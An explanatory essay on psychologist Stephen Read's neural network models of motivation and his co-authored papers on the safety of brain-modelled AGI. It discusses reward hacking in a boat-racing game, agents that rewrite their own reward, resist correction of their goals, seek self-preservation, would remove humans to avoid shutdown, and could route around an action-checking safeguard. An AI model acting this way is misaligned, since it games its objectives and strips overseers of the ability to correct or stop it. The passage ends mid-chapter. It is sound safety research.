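# Stephen J. Read and the safety of AI modelled on the human brain

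## Stephen J. Read and his neural network models of motivation, 1984 to 2018

Stephen J. Read is a social psychologist at the University of Southern California (USC) who builds computer models of human motivation and personality. His models are neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass signals through connections of varying strength. In 2017 and 2018 he also co-wrote two works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) with the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and two of O'Reilly's regular collaborators, David Jilk and Seth Herd.

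Both works concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. Engineers might reach AGI by several routes. The four authors took up one of them, neuromorphic AGI, which imitates the essential computations of the human brain. (Computer engineers also use "neuromorphic" for chips with brain-like circuits. Here the word refers to the system's design, whatever hardware it runs on.)

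The human brain has a motivation system, which assigns value to possible actions and thoughts based on the person's goals. It starts with basic drives, such as hunger, curiosity or the wish for company, which are present before a child has learned any concept. Experience builds on these drives, largely through reinforcement learning, in which rewarded actions become more likely. An AGI that closely copied the brain would probably need some version of this system. What it wanted, and how it resolved conflicts between its wants, would then matter a good deal to the people around it. Read had been studying motivation and its conflicts in humans for thirty years.

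### A psychologist of goals

According to USC's Dornsife College, Read received his doctorate in social psychology from the University of Texas at Austin in 1981. He then spent a year at Yale with Robert Abelson, a psychologist who studied belief systems, and two years at Northwestern University with Reid Hastie. He has been at USC since 1984. His early papers deal with how people explain one another's actions. During the 1990s he began to model these explanations with neural networks, and he later did the same for attitude change and legal decisions. In separate work, much of it with his USC colleague Lynn Miller, he used brain scans and interactive games to study sexual risk-taking among men who have sex with men.

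Read had also worked on machines and the risks of technology before 2017. USC Dornsife's *Publications* (2023), a list of his papers, begins with a 1978 study of how people weigh the risks and benefits of technologies, which he co-wrote three years before his doctorate. From 2005 he and Miller worked on software that gave simulated people distinct personalities, and two conference papers in 2008 extended the approach to controlling uncrewed vehicles. In 2010 he and others proposed a catalogue of human motives as a principled basis for the motives of artificial agents. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (Talevich, Read and colleagues, 2017) expanded the catalogue from an earlier list of 135 motives to 161, partly because the earlier list included so few things that people try to avoid, such as rejection or anxiety.

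### The Virtual Personalities model

In 1987, Read and Miller argued that a personality trait is basically a structure of goals, together with the plans, resources and beliefs that serve them. On this view, a sociable person is someone whose goal of being with others is chronically active. Read's main model, Virtual Personalities, builds this idea into a neural network that produces behaviour, so that Read and Miller could change a goal's strength and see how the behaviour changed.

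The first version appeared in Read and Miller's *Virtual Personalities* (2002). It had an approach system, which responded to possible rewards, and an avoidance system, which responded to threats. Each contained two families of goals, "agentic" ones about getting ahead and "communal" ones about getting along. A third system set the overall level of restraint. By adjusting how active each goal and how sensitive each system was, Read and Miller produced virtual persons whose patterns of behaviour across situations resembled familiar personality types.

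A much larger version followed in *Psychological Review* in 2010. Its inputs described the situation (where the virtual person was, with whom, doing what) and personal resources such as money. Its output was one of 43 behaviours, among them drinking alcohol, working extra hard and telling jokes. The goals lay between input and output, along with two "hidden" layers, groups of units that learn to respond to combinations of features. Read and his co-authors trained the network on situations paired with goals and situations paired with behaviours, then ran eight simulations to see whether it reproduced known findings. In one, stronger inhibition made the network switch less often between behaviours. In another, they raised two avoidance goals and made the avoidance system slightly more sensitive than the approach system, and the virtual person became socially withdrawn, much like people who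 are unusually sensitive to rejection.

The 2010 version had no body, but later versions added one. *The Virtual Personalities Neural Network Model* (Read, Brown and colleagues, 2018) gave the fullest account of how the model's parts fit together and which parts of the brain they represent. One step of the 2018 model runs as follows.

Features of the surroundings activate units in an environment layer. The important features are affordances, which are signs that a goal could be met there. For example, food on a table affords eating, and a classroom affords achievement. At the same time, an interoceptive layer registers the body's state and needs, such as hunger, fatigue or loneliness. Read and his colleagues assign this layer to the posterior insula, a region of the cortex that signals when the body is out of balance.

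Both layers send activation to the motives. Approach motives (company, dominance, mating) and avoidance motives (escaping physical harm or social rejection) have separate layers, which represent a circuit joining the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens. At this stage, motives compete only within their own layer, where strong ones suppress weak ones. Each layer passes its winning motives to a behaviour layer, where the possible actions compete and the most active one is carried out.

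The action changes the inputs for the next step. Eating removes food from the table and also reduces hunger.

How active a motive becomes depends on a rule that Read took from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. Berridge distinguishes wanting a reward, which depends on the chemical messenger dopamine, from liking it, which depends on the brain's opioids. Wanting is the product of the cue and the need. In *Personality/Motivational Dynamics in the Everyday Life of a College Student*, the guide to a later runnable version of the model, Read adds a chronic baseline for each motive. In symbols:

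**wanting = baseline + (cue × need)**

Because the second term is a product, each factor limits the effect of the other. A banquet adds little to the wanting of food in someone who has just eaten, and hunger adds nothing to it when there is no food nearby. But hungry people do look for food when there is none around, so Read and colleagues added a direct connection from need to "seeking" behaviours, which send the virtual person to look for a place where the need can be met.

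An executive layer, which represents part of the prefrontal cortex, can maintain a goal and send it extra activation so that it survives competition from passing temptations. A separate link runs directly from the environment to behaviour, bypassing the motives, and produces habits. A rat that has pressed a lever for food often enough may keep pressing when it is full, and damage to the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, makes its behaviour depend on its goals again. An agent built on this plan would therefore do some things to achieve a result and others only because a cue triggered them.

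Individuals differ in the baseline of each motive and the sensitivity of each of the two broad systems. Steady background dopamine makes the approach system more responsive and the avoidance system less so, which the authors connect with extraversion. They suggest a similar role for serotonin in avoidance, though they call this speculative. The strength of the executive layer captures part of conscientiousness. These settings can also interact, as when a strong approach system overrides weak control and produces one form of impulsiveness.

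People also learn from experience what a situation signals. Someone whose classmates have repeatedly shut them out may come to treat a party as a cue for humiliation, while others treat it as a cue for company. A learned cue can also strengthen an action that the person learned separately, as long as both lead to the same reward, and Read and colleagues think this effect underlies a great deal of human behaviour. Sometimes a cue even strengthens an action that leads to a different reward. In an experiment that Read and colleagues cite, people who had learned to press a button for popcorn pressed harder when they saw a cue for cashew nuts. The researchers suspect that this second effect explains why extraverts also tend to be open to new experience, but the 2018 model does not include it.

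### One virtual student, then many

The college-student version is small enough to follow by hand. It has seven cues, seven needs, seven motives and twelve behaviours, which line up like this:

| Cue | Need | Motive | Behaviour | If the cue is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Affiliation | Affiliation (approach) | Hang out | Seek company |
| Library | Achievement | Achievement (approach) | Study | Seek somewhere to study |
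| Food | Hunger | Hunger (approach) | Eat | Seek food |
| Mate | Sex | Sex (approach) | Have sex | Seek sex |
| Bed | Sleep | Sleep (approach) | Sleep | Seek somewhere to sleep |
| Social situation | Social anxiety | Avoid rejection (avoidance) | Avoid socialising | – |
| Danger | Fear | Avoid harm (avoidance) | Leave | – |

In the first stage of training, the network learns which motive each combination of cue and need should activate, and it ends up with a roughly multiplicative relationship. In the second stage, it learns which behaviour goes with which motive.

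Suppose a sociable student, with a baseline of 0.3 for affiliation and 0.1 for achievement, is sitting in the library with a friend. (The numbers are invented, and the real network resolves competition between motives less neatly.) The friend is a cue for affiliation and the library is a cue for achievement, both with strength 0.8. The student's need for affiliation is 0.5 and need for achievement is 0.6. The motive for affiliation is then 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.70 and the motive for achievement is 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.58, so the student chats. An hour later, the need for affiliation has dropped to 0.1 and the need for achievement has risen to 0.7. Affiliation is now at 0.38 and achievement at 0.66, so the student opens a book.

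A second student has the opposite baselines and the same starting needs. This student scores 0.50 for company and 0.78 for achievement, and so begins by studying. After an hour of work, the need for achievement has fallen to 0.1 and the need for company has risen to 0.7, so the second student looks for someone to chat with just as the first starts work. An observer who saw them only then would mistake the sociable student for the studious one, but could correct the mistake by looking at their average behaviour over a whole term.

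This is the puzzle that Read, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Personalities*, set out to explain: how one system can yield stable differences between people and large swings within each of them. The psychologist William Fleeson had tracked people's everyday behaviour and found that one person's behaviour varies at least as much from situation to situation as people differ from one another. With two different computational models, Read and his co-authors showed that fixed motives combined with changing situations, changing needs and competition among motives are enough to produce both. (In the college-student program, the part that carries the consequences of one action forward to the next is still marked as not yet implemented.)

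The second demonstration concerns personality structure. Psychologists often study this by giving questionnaires to many people and applying factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that rise and fall together. They usually find five broad dimensions, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Factor analysis does not explain why there should be these five. In *Virtual Personalities*, a 2017 book chapter with the same main title, Read, Droutman and Miller proposed that the five dimensions reflect how human motives are organised.

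To make the case, they built a network with structured motives and trained it to associate a different cluster of behaviours with each motive. They then created many virtual persons who differed in their chronic motives, put each one in various situations, recorded what they did and factor-analysed the results as if they had come from human subjects. The factors matched the network's motive structure, and the researchers recovered the Big Five from them.

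### How much of the result was built in

Much of this result was built into the model. If a network has learned that telephoning friends, going to parties and chatting in the library all serve affiliation, then virtual persons with a high baseline for affiliation will do more of all three. The three behaviours will therefore be correlated across the population, and factor analysis will produce a factor. Read and colleagues say in the chapter's introduction, before describing any runs, that the factors will map onto the motives in the model. The Big Five also influenced the model earlier, because Read and Miller drew on studies of the structure of personality tests, among other research, when they decided which systems to include.

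The exercise is still informative. Competition between motives is nonlinear and the situations add variation of their own, so the structure of the motives might have been lost in the resulting behaviour, but it was preserved. The simulations show that organised motives are sufficient to produce something like the Big Five. They do not show that human personality actually arises in this way, and a model designed around a quite different theory might recover the same five factors.

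The variation within one person is even weaker evidence, since almost any system whose needs fade once met will do different things at different times. The evidence would be stronger if the model predicted how much a particular person varies, and when. The eight simulations of 2010 have the same limitation, since they reproduce the general shape of known effects, but Read and his co-authors did not fit them to the data from any one experiment.

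Read and colleagues acknowledge that their work so far is "more akin to plausible computational models", and write that the next step is to predict the behaviour of individuals whom researchers can measure. They also acknowledge that the model includes wanting but not liking, and the steady level of dopamine but not the brief bursts and dips that occur when a reward is better or worse than expected. These bursts and dips play an important part in learning what predicts reward.

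The second omission matters most for how Read and his co-authors later used this kind of psychology. In the college-student version, at least, the virtual persons do not learn by reinforcement. During training, the program supplies the correct motive or behaviour as a target, and the network adjusts its connections to match. The model is therefore much more informative about how a fixed set of drives competes for control than about how an agent's goals might change as it learns, which became the subject of the 2018 chapter.

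### The link to O'Reilly

The missing piece was close to O'Reilly's speciality. He had modelled reward learning and dopamine since the 2000s, and Read was already building with his tools. The Virtual Personalities networks run in Leabra, a framework for brain-like neural networks that began as O'Reilly's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996. Read and colleagues give several reasons for choosing it. Competition among the units of a layer is built in and easy to adjust, which suits a theory about competing motives. Connections run in both directions, as they mostly do in the brain. A single learning rule both strengthens connections between units that are active together and adjusts connections to reduce the network's errors.

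Read and colleagues warn that a model built in Leabra does not automatically share Leabra's resemblance to the brain. Their own model represents what the brain's systems do and how those systems are organised relative to one another, but they make no claim about the detailed wiring. The same caution applies to neuromorphic AGI, whose resemblance to the brain depends on which features engineers copy and how closely.

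From 2015 Read and O'Reilly also shared a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for "A Neurobiologically-based Neural Network Model of Risky Decision-making", a project to model the main components of the brain at work when people take risks. Read's faculty profile, USC Dornsife's *Stephen Read*, lists Read, Miller, their colleague John Monterosso and O'Reilly as the investigators, with $1,804,304 in funding for 2015 to 2018. O'Reilly took part through eCortex, a company where he has been chief scientist since 2006. O'Reilly's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the company's subcontract as $720,000 from October 2015 to September 2019. The 2018 account of the Virtual Personalities model was one product of the grant.

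O'Reilly records a second, much smaller award that began in the same month. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave $25,000 for a project on the "Stability of Neuromorphic Motivational Systems", led by Herd with O'Reilly as co-investigator. Read's papers with Herd, O'Reilly and Jilk are on the same subject.

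## The 2017 paper: reasoning about brain-modelled AI by comparison with humans

The first of the two joint works, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (Jilk, Herd and colleagues, 2017), appeared in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. It defended anthropomorphic reasoning, which means predicting or explaining a system's behaviour by comparison with human minds. Writers on AI safety usually warn against this habit.

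They argue that because a neuromorphic AGI would copy human cognition, knowledge of humans is a fair guide to how it would behave. Critics consider this route to AGI especially dangerous, partly because its builders could offer no guarantee of safety. They reply that such guarantees will be hard to get for any kind of AGI. They add that the drives that make people seek one another out may be essential for intelligence to develop, and could also help make the system friendly to humans.

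### When comparison with humans works

The best-known warning comes from the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Yudkowsky argued that this works because evolution gave everyone much the same mental equipment. If a useful adaptation needed ten genes and half the population carried each of them, only about 1 person in 1,000 would have all ten, so the adaptation would rarely help anyone. Complex adaptations therefore have to be almost universal within a species, and people in every known culture share the same basic emotions.

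AI designs have no common ancestry, so two of them could differ more than a person differs from a petunia. People still compare AI with humans. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people heard stories about "Uncomp", an imaginary superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They still pictured it in strongly human terms.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the same point about motives in *The Superintelligent Will*. An intelligent alien would at least have evolved, so it might well want food or safety. But an AI might want only to count grains of sand, a goal that engineers would find easier to build in than human-like values.

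But Yudkowsky's reasoning allows for an exception. He criticizes people who know only that something is intelligent and fill in the rest from human experience. If empathy works between humans because they share mental machinery, it should also work, to some extent, for a machine that shares that machinery. Bostrom describes a similar possibility, which he calls "predictability through inheritance". A digital mind made directly from a human template might keep the template's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

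Bostrom had in mind whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of one particular brain. Jilk and colleagues extend the idea to a system that copies only the brain's essential computations. This is a considerable step, because an emulation would reproduce even the features that nobody understands, while a neuromorphic AGI would contain only what its engineers had identified as essential. Engineers concentrating on intelligence might have overlooked what makes people kind.

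The comparison can draw on psychology and neuroscience as well as empathy. These fields often correct what an observer would guess. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) single out this advantage in their summary of the paper in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, noting that researchers already know a great deal about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the system's training.

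### Is the brain-like route more dangerous?

Everitt and colleagues also call the proposal controversial, and trace the objections to Yudkowsky and to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The worry is that even an emulated human might behave less morally than the original, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. A neuromorphic AGI could be worse still, since it might lack safeguards that an exact copy would retain. LessWrong's short entry *Neuromorphic AI* adds that an AI designed from scratch might have a design clean enough for its makers to prove things about it, whereas people who copy a brain may understand it only well enough to make it run.

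The authors replied that proofs will probably be hard to obtain for any AGI. One of them, Jilk, had made the detailed case in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016), which the Future of Life Institute also helped to fund. Jilk asked whether a computer program could examine any agent and report whether it would always behave well.

In Jilk's model, an agent works in cycles. It acts, then receives a new perception, then acts again. A history is the full record of its actions and perceptions so far, and a set of rules sorts all possible histories into good and bad. An agent follows a policy P, which picks an action for each history. It passes the test if this condition holds:

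**for every good history h and every possible next perception x, the history "h, then P(h), then x" is also good.**

Jilk shows that some policies pass and others fail. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, then settles the question. It says that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. (The published proof has a small gap. It assumes that for each possible next perception some action would be good, but the agent must act before the perception arrives. Assuming that at least one action is good whatever comes next closes the gap.)

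No checker could work for every agent, as a simple case shows. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly while it runs a long calculation and misbehaves as soon as the calculation ends. To determine whether the agent always behaves well, the checker must determine whether the calculation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for every calculation.

Jilk acknowledges that it may still be possible to prove something about one particular agent. An agent that never acts, for example, is easy to prove safe. Engineers could also add a filter, which Jilk calls a "deontological governor", to check each proposed action against the rules and replace any that broke them. They would need to verify only the filter, and the agent could go on learning.

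The more serious difficulty is writing the rules. Jilk gives the example of "never kill a human". A list of forbidden methods will always be incomplete, and an agent with something to gain from a death will find a method not on it. If the rule instead forbids causing a death, someone has to define "cause", which is no easier. Predicting which actions lead to deaths would also require a complete model of the physical world and the people in it. People might therefore still come to harm even if a flawless proof showed that the agent obeys its rules. Jilk concludes that "to a significant extent we will simply have to take our chances".

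Rice's theorem does not imply that all designs are equally risky. As Yudkowsky had already pointed out, the theorem applies just as much to whether a computer chip multiplies correctly, yet engineers still make reliable chips because they choose designs they can understand. Similarly, some AGI designs might be much easier to prove things about than others, even though no method covers them all.

Jilk answers that chip-making is a solved problem with stable specifications, while an AGI project would keep changing its design and would need a new proof each time. A learning system would be harder still, because the proof would have to cover everything it might experience. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they are practical obstacles that better proof tools could reduce, and they may be larger for some designs than for others. Jilk also accepts that some methods might give some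 confidence that one approach is safer than another.

So the reply works against anyone who promises certainty from a design made from scratch, but it does not show that a brain-like design is as safe as one whose parts engineers can inspect and partly verify. That would be true only if knowledge of humans made up for the brain-like design being harder to inspect. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody yet knew whether other safety methods would produce guarantees stronger than the trust people might place in a neuromorphic AGI.

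### Social drives and the growth of intelligence

The paper's most distinctive claim is that basic drives promoting social interaction may be essential for developing cognitive abilities. If so, engineers would have to include such drives just to make the system intelligent, and could then build on them for safety.

The 2017 paper cites a good deal of developmental psychology. Valenza and colleagues reported in 1996 that newborn babies prefer to look at face-like patterns. John Bowlby's attachment theory describes an inborn tendency to stay close to a caregiver. Lev Vygotsky held that children first meet the higher forms of thinking in exchanges with other people and only later use them alone, and Michael Tomasello traces distinctively human thought to cooperation. Together, these works suggest how a social drive could support learning. A baby who is drawn to faces spends time near adults,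 hears them talk and notices what they attend to. This gives it regular chances to learn things that it could not have looked for on purpose and might otherwise miss.

The undated paper *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* combines similar ideas. It cites evidence that helpful social behaviour spurred the growth of human cognition, and proposes that robots should acquire social abilities in stages.

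This evidence concerns children, who must learn from the people around them, but machines can learn in other ways. Large language models, which *Bounded Alignment* (2025) contrasts with biological intelligence, learned language and a great deal of reasoning from text without first having social drives. People wrote that text, so the models did in a sense learn from others, but they did not have to seek anyone out. Social drives are therefore not necessary for every kind of advanced intelligence. They may still be necessary for a system that has to learn much as a child does, and the 2017 paper's claim is most plausible in that narrower form.

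The claim also bears on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent agent could devote itself to making paperclips, and its intelligence would give it no reason to stop. Bostrom describes the thesis as a claim about which agents are logically possible. He adds that some combinations may be unstable, since an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

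If a human-like mind could not develop without social drives, any AGI built by the brain-like route would need them at some stage, and its engineers could not choose just any goal at the start. The thesis would still hold, because other routes could lead to the paperclip maker. Even on the brain-like route, a system might need the drives only while it was developing. Its makers could later weaken them, or the system could outgrow them, and its intelligence might remain.

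Being social is also different from being kind. People seek company to help one another, but also to compete, show off and deceive. The motives in Read's own models include dominance as well as affiliation. A system might need to take an interest in people to learn from them, yet not care whether they flourish. The authors offer social drives as a starting point for friendly behaviour, but anyone who builds on the idea would still have to specify which drives to include and how strong each should be.

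### Drives that switch off

Many human drives weaken once satisfied, which also matters for safety. In their 2018 chapter *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues contrast the human system with the "goal maximizer" of much AGI safety writing, an agent that pursues a single goal as far as it can. People pursue a mix of goals, and the brain registers when a bodily need has been met, as when a hungry person finds food. In Read's models, too, a motive weakens as its need fades.

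Suppose two artificial agents keep an office supplied with paperclips, and each has 900 in stock. (The numbers are invented.) The first has a satiating drive, so each clip is worth one point until the stock reaches 1,000, and further clips are worth nothing. The second has an unbounded drive, so every clip is worth one point however large the stock gets. Both also have a social drive that subtracts 500 points if they do something their human colleagues would hate. Each agent can either order a box of 100 clips or melt down the building's lifts to make a million.

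| | Order 100 clips | Melt down the lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Satiating drive | +100 | +100 − 500 = −400 |
| Unbounded drive | +100 | +1,000,000 − 500 = +999,500 |

The first agent orders the box. It then gains nothing from more clips until somebody uses some, so its other drives determine what it does next. The second agent melts down the lifts. A stronger social drive would only delay this. If upsetting people lost the agent two million points, it would still gain more than it lost by making three million clips.

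Satiation is an advantage here, but it does not make an agent harmless. Suppose the first agent has its 1,000 clips and sees a 1 per cent chance that someone will steal them all. Removing that risk is worth 10 points, so the agent will take any precaution that loses it fewer than 10 points, and it may keep finding new precautions to take. It also knows that the office will need more clips next month. As Bostrom argues, an agent whose goals extend into the future has a reason to preserve itself so that it can pursue them, even if those goals are modest.

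An engineer does not need to copy the brain to get this benefit. Everitt and colleagues note that the worst side effects seem to arise when a system pushes a target to the extreme, and they describe other ways to prevent this. One is quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from a range of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best.

Some human wants, such as hunger, can be satisfied, but people are rarely rich enough to stop wanting more money. Herd and colleagues point out that people pursue wealth, and even stamp collecting, while their neighbours go hungry. An AGI that copied the human ability to acquire new goals might also acquire goals that can never be satisfied, even if every drive it started with had a limit.

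### Upbringing

The other part of the proposal was training, and Everitt and colleagues report that Jilk and his co-authors thought knowledge of human drives would help in designing a good programme. The developmental research they cite suggests what such a programme might include. In a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children who had watched an adult attack an inflatable doll were more likely to attack it themselves. Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata found in 2016 that preschool children were less willing to wait for a bigger treat if they had seen the adult offering it behave badly towards someone else. If a neuromorphic AGI learned in the same way, the people who raised it would have to be careful about how they behaved as well as the instructions they gave.

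What a learner gains from its upbringing also depends on its innate traits. A puppy and a child can grow up in the same home, but only the child learns to talk and to feel guilty about breaking a promise. A kind household would do little for an AGI that had no interest in approval or company, except perhaps teach it how kind people behave and how to imitate them when that was useful.

### The likeness has to include motivation

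The paper uses "neuromorphic" broadly. A note describes the AI company DeepMind, which Bostrom had recently called the leader in the race to AGI, as working mainly with "neuromorphic deep learning methods". Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, which resemble the brain in some ways. The paper cites a study that compared these networks with the parts of the brain that handle sight and hearing. Reinforcement learning, which DeepMind used to train programs to play video games, also has a counterpart in the brain's dopamine system.

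Similarities in how humans and programs learn do not give a program human motives. Everitt and colleagues recount a 2016 case in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game by reinforcement. Because its reward did not quite match the aim of winning, it went round in circles, crashing into obstacles, instead of winning the race. A human player might also discover the trick, but would probably get bored with it or want to beat someone. We can correctly predict from human learning that the program will repeat whatever earns points, but we have no reason to expect from it that the program will care about the race.

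Copying human motivation would also take some precision. In Read's 2010 simulations, adjusting a few avoidance settings was enough to make a virtual person socially withdrawn. An AGI that had every human drive, but in the wrong proportions, could differ just as much from the people its designers had in mind, and could be much more powerful than they are.

Even a faithful copy would be only as safe as a human with the same power. Herd and colleagues thought this would be safe enough. They wrote in the 2018 chapter that most humans are "(arguably) benevolent enough" that, given nearly unlimited power, they would probably make other people much better off. The evidence for this is thin, since no human has ever had such power, and psychologists have studied kindness only in people who lived among others able to resist them.

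Some researchers would copy human motives but leave out most of the brain. Everitt and colleagues describe a proposal by Sarma and Hay to start from the values that humans share with other mammals and let machine learning work out the details from human behaviour. This approach would copy motivation first, whereas a company that wanted a capable system quickly would more likely start with perception and learning, and add social drives only if it needed them. The paper's argument for safety therefore relies heavily on its claim about child development. If a brain-like system can become intelligent without social drives, its builders may well leave them out, and people could not then infer what the system wants by comparing it with humans.

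## The 2018 chapter: four ways an intelligent agent's goals can change

An AGI built with human-like drives might not keep them. People come to want different things as they learn, and a machine that learned in a similar way could start out friendly and end up otherwise. The Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $98,400 for Herd to study this problem. (The $25,000 in O'Reilly's *Curriculum Vitae* may be O'Reilly's share.)

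According to the Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Stability of Neuromorphic Motivational Systems*, Herd's team planned to run a neural network model of human decision-making, and some non-biological variations on it, in a highly simplified environment to see how the models' behaviour changed as they learned. The team also wanted to know whether learning could keep such a system safe as it became more intelligent.

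Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Herd*, reported that Herd and Jilk had spent the first year discussing the theory while the underlying model was developed further in another project, and that they planned to run the simulations over the next two years. No published results from those simulations are easy to find, and the grant record lists none.

The theory did appear, in the 2018 chapter *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. The grant had covered two accidental kinds of change, motivation drift and representation drift. In the chapter, Herd and colleagues added two that an agent makes on purpose:

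| | Accidental | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in what the agent wants** | Motivation drift: a person learns to like mushrooms | Motivation hacking: a person accepts an implant that produces constant bliss |
| **Change in how the agent sees the world** | Representation drift: a person decides that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection | Representation hacking: an agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones |

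### How new wants arise

Motivation drift comes from the way the brain learns about reward. When something reliably predicts a reward, it becomes rewarding itself, and people pursue it for its own sake. Money is the standard example. Banknotes are useless to a baby, but an adult who has exchanged enough of them for food and comfort will work hard to get more. The neuroscientist Montague has called this ability a human "superpower", because it lets people care about things that evolution could not have prepared them for.

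It also makes people unpredictable. They switch political sides, and some go from hating drugs to taking them and back again. An engineer could prevent this by hard-wiring the goals. The agent could still learn that money leads to food, but money would never acquire value of its own. Each time the agent considered earning money, it would have to trace the whole chain from money to the goal its designers had written in.

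### Why fixed goals can still go wrong

Hard-wiring fixes the wording of a goal, but the agent's understanding of the words can still change. Herd and colleagues borrow an example from Pärnpuu's 2016 thesis, in which an agent must make as many diamonds as possible. Its designers define a diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. When the agent learns about quarks, its new picture of matter may contain nothing that clearly corresponds to the "carbon atom" in its instructions.

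Diamonds are an easy case compared with human happiness, for which nobody has a physical description. An agent told to make people happy might start with conventional methods, then learn more about the brain and conclude that forcibly giving everyone heroin would work better. Its designers could tell it to check its interpretation with them first, which the chapter supports, but an instruction such as "do what I mean" can also shift in meaning. If the designers instead name particular people for the agent to obey, outsiders may find a way to impersonate those people.

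Herd and colleagues suggest that acquired wants protect humans from this problem. They take another example from Pärnpuu, of a Christian who loses their faith but goes on helping the poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the believer values an afterlife at 100 points and thines that helping the poor raises the chance of reaching it by 20 percentage points. An agent that recalculates the value of helping every time gets 20 points while it believes in the afterlife and 0 once it stops. In an agent that learns by association, helping has acquired 20 points of its own, which remain after the agent loses its belief. The person may then find a new reason for helping, such as common decency.

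The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had proposed a similar design, in which so many concepts carry some value that altering the meaning of any one of them cannot change the whole system much.

This protection preserves bad values as well as good ones, so someone whose church taught them to despise outsiders may go on despising them after leaving it. Learned values also tend to fade in reinforcement learning when the reward stops. A former believer who still helps others would probably need some other reward, such as gratitude or self-respect, to keep helping for long.

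### An agent that can edit its own reward

Herd and colleagues use "wireheading" for any change an agent makes to its own motivations or representations so that its goals become easier to meet. The term comes from a 1969 story by Larry Niven, which drew on animal experiments, and it originally meant stimulating the brain's pleasure centres with an electric current.

The chapter describes an imaginary implant that makes every moment profound, beautiful and intensely pleasant. It switches off long enough each day for its owner to eat and stay healthy, and it has none of the usual drawbacks of drugs. Someone who wants the greatest total of future reward should accept it, but someone who wants to finish a novel or raise a child should refuse, because the implant would stop them caring enough to do so. An AGI able to rewrite its own reward system would face much the same choice.

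Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out the mathematics. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a score. Let u₀ be the agent's present utility function, and u₁, u₂ and so on the functions it will have at later steps, which it can choose for itself. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be everything that has happened up to each step, and let γ be a number below 1 that makes distant scores count for less. An agent can then value its future in either of these ways:

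**by its future goals: u₁(h₁) + γu₂(h₂) + γ²u₃(h₃) + …**

**by its present goals: u₀(h₁) + γu₀(h₂) + γ²u₀(h₃) + …**

Suppose an agent runs a soup kitchen and scores one point for every day on which it feeds everyone who comes. It expects to manage this on 60 of the next 100 days. It then discovers that it can rewrite its utility function to score a point every day, whatever happens, after which it would have no reason to cook. (The numbers are again invented, and for simplicity every day counts equally.)

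| How the agent values the future | Leave the function alone | Rewrite it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its future goals | 60 | 100 | Rewrites |
| By its present goals, foreseeing that it would stop cooking | 60 | 0 | Refuses |
| By its present goals, assuming that it would go on cooking | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |

The last row shows why using present goals is not enough. An agent that overlooks how the change would affect its own behaviour has no reason to avoid it, and might make it by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. For an agent that scores the future by its future goals, switching to a function that always gives the maximum score is an optimal policy. An agent that uses its present goals and foresees the effects of changing itself will make only harmless changes, such as calculating faster.

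This safeguard has a serious drawback. If the designers have specified the wrong goal and try to correct it, the agent will resist, because it judges the correction by its present goals and sees it as just another harmful rewrite. An agent meant to learn human values gradually might even change itself so that it no longer learns.

Hacking would be dangerous to bystanders as well as useless to the designers. Herd and colleagues expect that an agent with a perfect source of reward would want to keep it for as long as possible. People might switch the agent off, and the only sure way to prevent that would be to get rid of them.

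### The cost of thinking ahead

Herd and colleagues agree with the logic of judging by present goals, and note that it could also apply to a reinforcement learner. But they are not entirely convinced without a detailed account of how an agent would choose its actions.

One of their worries is computing power. To refuse the rewrite, the soup-kitchen agent has to predict what would happen afterwards and score that outcome. This is model-based choice, as when a driver pictures the traffic on each possible route before choosing one. In model-free choice, the agent skips the prediction and relies on a learned estimate of how rewarding each option tends to be, as when a driver turns left because turning left has usually worked out well.

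If a decision has six steps with ten options at each, a full model-based search would examine a million sequences, whereas a model-free agent would compare ten stored estimates at each step. People seem to use model-based reasoning for only some decisions. An AGI would have more computing power, but it would also have to choose constantly between lines of thought, and predicting the consequences of each one could make it impractically slow.

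People have enjoyed many new pleasures, so they have acquired a want for new ones. Someone who pictures life with the implant quite accurately may therefore like the prospect, even judged by their present goals. Looking ahead protects an agent only if its present goals do not include feeling good.

The authors suggest a hybrid in which the agent chooses its thoughts in a model-free way but submits any action, including a change to its own motivation system, to a full model-based check. This would save a lot of computing, but thought and action may not be clearly separable. As the authors note earlier in the chapter, an agent can alter its picture of the world by directing its attention and learning. Under the hybrid, it could do so through a series of thoughts, none of which would trigger the check. They conclude that preventing motivation hacking seems possible in principle but may be prohibitively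 difficult in practice.

### Fooling oneself about the world

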